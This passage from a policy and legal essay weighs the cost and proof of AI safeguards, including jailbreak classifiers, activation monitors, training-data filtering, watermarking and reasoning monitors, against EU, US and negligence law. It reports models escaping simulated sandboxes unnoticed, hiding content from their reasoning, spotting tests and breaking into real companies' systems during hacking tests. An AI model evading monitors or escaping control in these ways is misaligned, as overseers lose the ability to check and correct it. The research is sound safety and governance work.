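|---|---|---|---|
| Previous pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 730 |
| Single full classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 380 |
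| Full classifier behind a small language model | 27.8 | 8.8 | 360 |
| Full classifier behind a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 500 |

If the previous pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the newest design adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. This is only an estimate, because the 3.5% comparison used a different build of the pair from the one that produced the 23.7% figure, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own figure of about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report a "40x" saving relative to the single full classifier, the most expensive of the four. Relative to the previous pair, the saving is about 29-fold.

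On a like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The headline drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, almost nine tenths, overstates the improvement. The newest design also refuses more requests than the one before it. Scientists probably bear some of the burden, because the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

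The evidence on failures is encouraging but thin. A serious failure is an attack that got harmful answers to at least six of eight test questions. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the newest design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old pair. If the new design were no better than the old pair, testers would have expected 3.7 failures and had about a 12% chance of seeing one or none (treating attempts as independent). The better argument for the new design is that nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. But expert attackers outside the bounty programme found such methods for the design with the small language model, after a lot of effort and with automated tools.

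The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI have all attacked versions of the classifiers to test them. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems from various developers, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The British government's announcement of that work, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. It also says that every system was still vulnerable and that protection varied between companies. A regulator could use this variation to argue that companies with weaker safeguards should catch up, since others have already shown that better protection is achievable.

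### Activity monitors at other companies

Anthropic's probe is one kind of activity monitor, a small program that uses a model's activations to detect misuse. Two other developers have published results for their own monitors, which matters for any legal test of whether a safeguard works outside the firm that invented it.

Google DeepMind built a monitor to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that it made about as few errors as a separate language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of requests it was least sure about to a language model reduced errors further. Google has since put monitors of this kind into public versions of Gemini.

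The monitors trained on short requests did badly on very long ones, and fixing this took new designs and more varied training data. More seriously, the improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adjusting their approach. Kramár and colleagues think this second weakness may be impossible to fix.

Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, published its own version in November 2026. It has about 350,000 adjustable parameters and runs on Beam, a model with about 501 billion. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set it to flag at most 5% of a collection of difficult but harmless conversations in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. At that setting it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model caught 72.7%.

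The monitor reduced the amount of text Beam could produce by only 0.6%, assuming an additional graphics processor runs the monitor. If a company used eight processors for the model, a ninth would add an eighth to its hardware, though sharing one monitor between several copies of the model would reduce this. Reflection's 5% is much higher than Anthropic's 0.05%, but the two figures aren't comparable because Reflection deliberately chose hard cases. They do show that cyberattacks are hard to filter, because security staff and criminals ask many of the same questions.

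Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that outside testers had developed against Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Because these were replays, nobody was trying to get past the monitor, so the result doesn't contradict Google's warning about attackers who adapt.

Three companies have therefore made the same basic method work cheaply on three different families of models. Each had to train a monitor for its own model, because activations in one model don't mean the same thing in another. But the method itself transfers, along with much of the knowledge of how to build the training data.

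### Removing dangerous material from training data

These filters do little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that hosts such a model can put a classifier in front of it, but a criminal who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Guarding only the closed models may therefore delay a cyberattacker by about half a year.

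Developers can instead remove dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They searched the training text for terms connected with biological weapons, ran a small classifier on the documents containing those terms, and discarded the ones it flagged as dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The resulting models did much worse on tests of the subject than models trained on unfiltered text, and equally well on unrelated tests.

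The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this far longer than models given safety training at the end. This is the best published evidence for a safeguard that keeps working after a model is released, but it comes from models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. A larger model might infer some of the missing material from the rest of its training data. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for instance through a search tool.

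Some companies already filter their training data. OpenAI said it had removed some hazardous material from the training data of the open-weight models it released in 2025, and Anthropic has published its own filtering experiments.

The figure of less than 1% applies only to a developer that is about to train a model. A developer that discovers the problem afterwards has to train a new model from scratch, and can't recall copies people have already downloaded. A court would therefore reach very different conclusions about what the developer could afford depending on whether it considered the time of training or the time of the injury.

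### Marking AI-generated text

Watermarking is about the cheapest safeguard to run, and some laws now require developers to mark their models' output. When a model writes text, it often has several suitable words to choose from. The usual method uses a secret key to favour some of them, and anyone with the key can later check whether a text contains more of the favoured words than chance would explain.

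Marked text is much easier to identify when it is long. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on average half the words in ordinary text match the key, compared with 60% in marked text. A marked text of 100 words would typically have 60 matches, but about 3 in 100 ordinary texts of that length would have at least as many. A marked text of 400 words would typically have 240 matches, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 ordinary texts of that length would reach that number. A teacher could reasonably rely on the result for the longer text but not the shorter one. Marking also works poorly where the model has little choice of words, as in a list of capital cities.

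Google tested its watermarking system, SynthID-Text, on about 20 million Gemini responses. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues report that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. Thorough rewriting or translation weakens the watermark. Users of an open-weight model control the software that chooses the words, so they can usually turn the watermark off.

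The larger cost may be lost customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had built an accurate text watermark but not released it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked its text and a rival didn't. A rule that applied to every developer would prevent most of that loss without any improvement in the technology, as long as users couldn't switch to an open-weight model.

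### Misaligned models and the problem of proof

Testers can measure how well a weapons filter works by attacking it 198,000 times and counting how often it fails. Misalignment is harder to measure because a model may detect a test and behave well only then, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from the company's own models is low. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the possible harms. The claims are weaker where they rely on safeguards alone. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its measures would prevent a catastrophe. The company also acknowledges that models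 may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

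The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change. Even so, the review makes it harder to call these safeguards mature. If the models are safe mostly because their capabilities are limited, the safety argument will stop holding as they improve, and making the safeguards cheaper wouldn't change that.

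A search Anthropic carried out in 2026 shows how little a safeguard's price has to do with how well it works. During tests of hacking skills, Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found this set, which contained a fourth incident from January, in August while gathering files for METR.

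Anthropic then checked 481 million transcripts in two stages, the same approach its classifiers use. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The review found no other cases as serious. Anthropic could evidently afford to review transcripts on that scale. It had missed the fourth incident because it hadn't known where to look.

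### How a safeguard can lose its proof

The most useful way to monitor AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, has been to read their reasoning. Many models write out their thoughts before acting, and a second model can check what they write. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR gave agents a hidden side task and measured how often a monitor noticed. When the agent was GPT-5, letting the monitor read its reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning or already caught it very often without the summaries.

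This safeguard looked fairly secure in the spring. In March OpenAI argued in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models had little ability to keep things out of their written reasoning when asked to. In May AISI interviewed 25 experts for a report, summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and concluded that existing methods largely worked, but that their foundations were likely to erode and nothing was mature enough to replace them.

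By December some of that erosion had happened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests of new models, most of them before release, and the accompanying paper says that several of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives the main figures:

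- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
- AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without raising an alarm. For earlier models the figure was under 15%.

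The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version that AISI tested with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The newest model AISI tested, which it identifies only by a code name, scored 32%, so the trend isn't steady. Because AISI told the models to escape unnoticed, the results show what they can do, not how often they would do it unprompted.

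The models had changed, not the monitors, partly because of ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some common training methods can make models better at controlling what they write. It predicts that monitoring models through their written reasoning will get harder as they become more intelligent.

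So far, readable reasoning has been an almost free by-product of how developers build models. If better models need less of it, developers may have to give up some performance to keep it, which would raise the alignment tax on this safeguard. Monitors that rely on actions alone may also get more expensive. METR found that, without access to the reasoning, an agent's chance of evading the monitor depended on how capable it was compared with the monitor. As agents improve, developers may therefore have to replace cheap monitors with more capable ones.

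Developers may be able to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor again after it has become harder. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its final answer. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. It isn't clear that this would work as well on the largest models.

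The earlier precedents have no real parallel to this kind of decay. A 2004 test of a table saw brake is still good evidence today because fingers don't change, but evidence that a monitor works on one AI model may not apply to its successor a few months later. A regulator would have had good grounds to write "monitor the model's reasoning" into a rule in March 2026, but by December would have needed to check whether the requirement still achieved much. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, so this might be hard to check.

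### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Cost | Evidence that it works | Who has tested it | Other developers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers | About 1% more computation, 0.05% of requests refused | Good against paid attackers, though experts have beaten earlier versions | Anthropic, paid outsiders, AISI, CAISI, FAR.AI | Likely to work, but each must train and test its own | Users can leave them out |
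| Activity monitors | Very little computation, sometimes an extra processor | Good on fixed tests, doubtful against attackers who adapt | Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI | Three companies have used the method, with a new monitor for each model | Only where a company hosts the model |
| Filtering training data | Under 1% of training computation, but needs a new model | Good on small models, unclear on the largest | Academic and government researchers, Anthropic | Yes, for future models | The best option so far, though users can supply the missing information |
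| Marking text | Almost no computation, possibly lost customers | Good on long, unedited text | Google, OpenAI | Yes | Users can usually switch it off |
| Monitoring for misaligned behaviour | A second model to check the first, affordable at large scale | Useful now but weakening, and no proof that it would catch a capable model | Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, AISI | Depends on how readable each model's reasoning is | Only if the person running the model chooses to |

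## Where the cost of a safeguard enters AI law today

Whether the law expects developers to adopt a cheap, proven safeguard depends largely on where they do business. As of early December 2026, several European rules require more of developers once a better safeguard is established. The main American state laws hold developers to plans they write themselves, so a cheaper safeguard changes little until a company rewrites its plan. Under American negligence law, a cheaper safeguard can raise the standard of care immediately, but only in a lawsuit that gets as far as a ruling.

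### Marking AI-generated content in Europe

The European Union's AI Act refers to cost most directly in Article 50(2), which requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026), the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Feasibility depends partly on implementation costs and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

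The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, delayed it until 2 December for systems already on the market.

In its 20 July guidelines on applying the test, the European Commission (2026) treats feasibility as objective, so a small company can't call a method infeasible because it lacks the staff to use it. But no company has to use a method that nobody has finished developing or put on the market. A company can separately object that a technique costs too much for the small extra benefit it brings, which is the same marginal comparison as in the Hand formula.

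The guidelines allow this argument only in narrow cases. A car's navigation system can rely on metadata, even though metadata is easy to strip out, if its output can't leave the car. Some technical documents that stay inside a company need no marking. The guidelines also exclude very short outputs and source code, which are among the cases where text watermarks work worst.

Companies must keep adapting their marking as the state of the art moves, so a cheaper method can change the duty without any amendment to the Act. Suppose a company already marks its audio clips, and an extra watermark that survives re-recording would add 30% to the cost of each clip. The company could argue that the improvement isn't worth the money. If engineers cut the cost to 1% and the method becomes accepted practice, that argument fails. (The numbers are invented.)

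The Commission has also published a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to Orrick, it calls for two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. A preparatory study for the European Commission (2026) compared ways of marking text by the Act's own criteria, and also by how much computation they need and how much they damage the writing.

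The code could delay increases in what the duty requires. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency* assures signatories that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. A signatory that uses both layers is therefore fairly safe, even if a better third method becomes cheap next year. The authorities could still legally ask for more, because codes under the AI Act don't create a presumption that a company has complied, but they have given signatories little reason to expect this.

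### A ban that depends on safeguards

The July amendment also made the right to sell some AI systems depend on their safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers an ordinary image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse.

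Under the amendment's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The preamble lists options such as cleaning training data, teaching the model to refuse, and classifying outputs. An unchanged system could therefore become illegal to put on the market because another company had proved a better filter. The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

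The text doesn't mention cost, but a provider could raise it under the word "reasonable". The same filter might also be reasonable for one provider but not another. The preamble says corrections after misuse should take account of how a system was released, including as open source, and a company that has published its model for download can't filter what users do with their copies.

Legislators acted because "nudification" apps had spread, not because filters had become cheap. But because working filters existed, legislators could limit the ban to image generators that lacked adequate protection. Otherwise, they would have had to choose between banning image generators that could produce such material and tolerating the abuse.

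### Two meanings of "state of the art"

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, such as loss of human control or help with weapons. The article does not mention cost. The details are in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Most leading Western developers signed it that year, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

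Signatories to the code recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk. The code defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". The Commission's guidelines on marking define it as a developed stage of technique that people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Article 8 of the AI Act, on high-risk systems, refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which seems closer to the guidelines' definition.

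The difference between being at the forefront and being accepted practice affects how early a safeguard can become an obligation. Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers were plausibly at the forefront as soon as the company published them, but not yet accepted practice. Activity monitors, which three companies have since built, fit both descriptions better.

One objection to this approach is that it is circular. The law requires developers to match the state of the art, but a few developers largely determine it, so if they all use weak safeguards, the law requires only weak safeguards. The code's history gives this objection some support. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. The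 drafters were to a large extent writing down what companies already said they did.

The code's definition partly answers the objection, because one ambitious company or academic laboratory can advance the forefront even if the rest of the industry does not. The definition in the marking guidelines is more vulnerable to it because it depends on general acceptance.

Signatories to the code also accept that if a developer shows it can get equal or better safety more efficiently, the new method should count as advancing the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. That is close to an official statement that cheaper safeguards should spread, but it appears in a recital, which guides interpretation and doesn't create a commitment.

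Elsewhere the code requires a developer's effort to be proportionate to the risk, and doesn't excuse developers from a safeguard because it is expensive. Small companies can use simplified procedures. A signatory has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if it isn't, add safeguards or hold the model back. A cheaper safeguard mainly saves the developer money, so it can afford to make a release that the code would otherwise rule out. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the required level of safety can vary between companies.

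The code deals with safeguards that weaken over time better than most of the precedents did. Signatories must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate, for instance if a safeguard has become much less effective. They must also report changes that affect how well safeguards work, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. AISI reported a closely related problem in December, so developers may soon have to explain what they are doing about it.

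According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering recalls, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may indicate the norms shaping global expectations. An American plaintiff could use the chapter as evidence that a safeguard was feasible.

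### Rules that waited for their standards

The Act's most detailed requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety equipment. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design, again without mentioning cost. The July amendment delayed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

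Legislators postponed an entire set of duties partly because of the cost of complying. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. Legislators concluded in the amendment's preamble that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in implementation costs. The problem behind those costs was missing instructions rather than expensive safeguards.

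The Commission had first proposed something close to an automatability trigger. The rules would have started to apply after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on the two later dates if it had not done so by then. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This avoids an incentive problem, because companies help write technical standards, and under the original proposal delays in writing them would have postponed the companies' own obligations.

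### American laws that require a published plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

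SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks but doesn't set a level of safety those frameworks must meet. Suppose one developer's framework promises weapons classifiers on every powerful model, and another's promises only to train its models to refuse. The first developer would break the law if it switched its classifiers off to save 1% of its computing costs, while the second complies without ever having had classifiers. Cheaper classifiers don't change what the law requires of the second developer until it rewrites its framework, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible.

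Cheaper safeguards are most likely to raise the legal standard through a clause about industry practice. Each framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If classifiers become cheap and most companies adopt them, a developer without them will find it harder to describe its approach credibly. Once a developer promises to use them, the state can enforce the promise. But the clause only requires a description of an approach, so a company could probably consider a practice, reject it and say so. A breakthrough at a single company also wouldn't count as consensus, even if it made a safeguard very cheap.

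SB 53's defenders see it as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The aim is to avoid locking in bad rules while the facts are changing. On this view, SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The truck brake case shows the value of evidence that regulators can check before they impose a mandate. SB 53 could produce some of that evidence, provided companies disclose enough detail for outsiders to compare their safeguards.

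New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January, adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Audits make it riskier for a company to publish a promise and ignore it. They may also spread good practice informally, since an auditor that has seen a cheap safeguard work at one company is likely to ask why another doesn't use it.

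### What a duty of reasonable care would have changed

California nearly adopted a different kind of law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It too would have required developers to publish a safety protocol, but it would also have required them to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

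Under that wording, the second developer in the example could not have defended itself by saying it had promised little. Once classifiers worked and cost 1%, the attorney general could have argued that leaving them out was unreasonable, whatever the company's protocol said. The bill also listed considerations for judging reasonable care, including whether a developer's protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models. If one or two leading developers had adopted a safeguard, the others would therefore have been under pressure to follow, even without an industry consensus.

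The veto had less effect on the law than this comparison suggests, because negligence law already imposes a duty of reasonable care on developers. SB 1047 would mainly have made that duty explicit for AI and let the state, as well as victims, enforce it. Newsom criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. His objections were not about the price of safeguards.

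### Voluntary promises and unfinished legislation

The main federal development of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise signed on 29 September by President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

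The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties and doesn't require any particular safeguard. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation after an alarming run of safety failures, and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, and the accord includes a promise to prevent unintended hacking. Safety incidents seem to have influenced the accord much more than the cost of safeguards did.

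The accord could still affect the law indirectly. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set best practices, which might become the "industry-consensus" practices that Californian frameworks have to address. A court could also treat them as evidence of what reasonable developers do. But competitors who meet to set best practices can also agree to hold them back, as the Justice Department accused the carmakers of doing.

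Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs in federal court. Other proposals would override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

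If Congress passes a law limiting the states, its wording about lawsuits will matter as much as its safety requirements. Two Supreme Court cases about cars show why. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The Court blocked the claim because the federal regulator had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints, partly to encourage better technology. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a family argued that a rear seat should have had a shoulder belt, not just a lap belt. The regulator had allowed lap belts mainly because shoulder belts weren't cost-effective, and the Court let the claim proceed.

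A federal AI rule could raise the same question. If a regulator let developers choose between safeguards to encourage new methods, the rule might block a lawsuit over a missing classifier. If the regulator declined to require classifiers only because they cost too much at the time, *Williamson* suggests that a jury could still find a developer at fault for not using one, particularly after the price had fallen. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by stating whether such lawsuits are allowed.

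Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In November 2026 Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report, *Guardrails for growth*. A committee can only recommend legislation, so the report doesn't change any developer's duty. British workplace law already has a test that takes the price of a safeguard into account, but it is unclear how far that test would protect someone harmed by a chatbot's advice.

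### How the written rules respond

| Rule | Where cost appears | When a cheaper, proven safeguard changes the duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, marking of content | Named in Article 50(2) | Once it is accepted practice, though signatories may only have to follow the code |
| AI Act, ban on intimate images without consent | Implied by "reasonable" | At once, if it sets a new state of the art |
| AI Act, most capable models | Not named, except as efficiency in the code | At once for signatories in principle, with a review at least yearly |
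| AI Act, high-risk systems | Not named | Not before December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not named | When the developer rewrites its framework |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Part of reasonable care | It would have been at once |
| White House accord | Not named | Never as a legal duty |

### Suits against chatbot makers

A cheaper safeguard might affect the outcome of a lawsuit even where it doesn't change what written rules require. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed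 in the conversations.

That was a significant step for software, and the judge's distinction also favours claims about separate safeguards. An expert can describe and price an age check or an alert to parents, and a plaintiff can present either as a reasonable alternative design. A claim that the model should have been kinder or wiser is harder to separate from its output. But the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether an age check would have been worth its cost.

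In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT could automatically refuse requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegation is right, the company had already paid for most of the safeguard. The main remaining drawback would be false alarms, such as cutting off a novelist, or someone in distress whom the conversation was helping.

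OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the suit. American evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later improvement to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements. California, however, allows such evidence in strict product liability claims. A developer that adds a cheap safeguard after an accident could therefore help the plaintiff prove that the safeguard was feasible.

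*Walters v. OpenAI* is the ruling that deals most directly with available safeguards. A radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, for several reasons. On negligence, the judge found that the host had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI had evidence that it led the industry in reducing such errors and warned users about them.

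With a published, working and affordable safeguard to cite, the plaintiff in *Walters* could at least have named a precaution that OpenAI left out. The court's reliance on OpenAI's position in the industry is more worrying, because a company can be ahead of its rivals and still omit a cheap precaution, a possibility *The T.J. Hooper* was meant to cover.

### Whether negligence can reach frontier developers

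Scholars disagree about how far negligence law can do this for the most advanced AI. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, defends negligence law because it focuses on the people who build and test a system. He thinks developers could not excuse themselves by saying that they didn't know about a commonly used technique or that the whole industry lags behind. But he wouldn't expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it isn't well established in practice. A company that had signed the European code could therefore be expected to adopt a safeguard well before an American court would expect it.

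Choi also argues that "customary care", the usual standard for doctors, may suit AI better while experts still disagree about good practice. Developers would then be liable only for departing from an established custom, and they could follow a respectable minority approach. He sees advantages in this standard because experts would have to explain the custom in court, and some practices would be plainly unacceptable under any approach. But the standard would bring the same delay for cheap safeguards as it does in medicine.

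Critics such as the law professor Gabriel Weil doubt that any version of negligence liability is enough. A negligence plaintiff normally has to identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and a developer could take every reasonable step and still cause a disaster. A court is also more likely to ask whether a filter was missing than whether the company should have built the model at all. Weil therefore favours strict liability, with punitive damages available even where a company narrowly avoids causing a much larger disaster.

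Choi replies that strict liability pushes companies to use what they know about reducing harm. If developers don't know how to reduce harm at a reasonable cost, he argues, strict liability penalizes them without producing better safeguards. He accepts that people who think AI isn't ready for release may prefer strict liability for that reason.

Much of the disagreement depends on the type of harm. For weapons filters, a plaintiff could name the precaution, cite its price and show that other companies use it, so the main obstacles would be causation and the criminal's intervening act. For a misaligned model, METR's review suggests that even Anthropic can't yet show that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. A plaintiff would struggle to prove that a rival should have copied those safeguards, or that copying them would have helped.

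## How alignment research could be aimed at raising legal standards

The plaintiff in *Walters v. OpenAI* lost partly because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. Researchers could supply that evidence for future plaintiffs and regulators, but a result can impress other researchers and still be of little use in court. Judging from the legal tests and precedents so far, a new safeguard has the best chance of raising a standard if:

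- its cost is public, in units that a court or an agency can use
- outsiders have measured how well it works
- it works on other companies' models
- someone can check whether a company is using it
- no patent or secret stops other companies from adopting it

### What each requirement is for

AI researchers usually give a safeguard's cost as a percentage of computation. Permit authorities under the Clean Air Act compare dollars per ton of pollution, and the Hand formula compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it averts, so someone has to convert the percentage before it is much use. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year running its models, handles 2 billion exchanges and receives 200 serious requests for help with a weapon. A classifier that adds 1% to computation costs $2 million. If it also refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, and each refusal loses $1 of business, that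 is another $1 million. Stopping 190 of the 200 requests therefore costs about $15,800 each. If one such request in 10,000 would otherwise lead to $500 million of damage, stopping each one averts $50,000 of expected harm, and leaving out the classifier looks unreasonable. (The 1% and 0.05% are close to Anthropic's figures, and the other numbers are invented.)

The refusals make up a third of that cost, although the usual 1% figure leaves them out. A developer with a hundredth of the traffic would pay about a hundredth of these running costs, but it might need just as many staff to train the classifier. A paper that reported running and fixed costs separately would help a court decide what was reasonable for a small company.

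Outside measurement matters most to agencies, because they have to defend their evidence. EPA's first cement rule failed because of test data the agency hadn't defended, and the truck brake rule failed because the devices broke down when ordinary hauliers used them. Federal judges also screen expert testimony. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), they consider whether the expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known error rate is, and whether the field accepts it. A company's announcement of its own results does poorly on most of these criteria.

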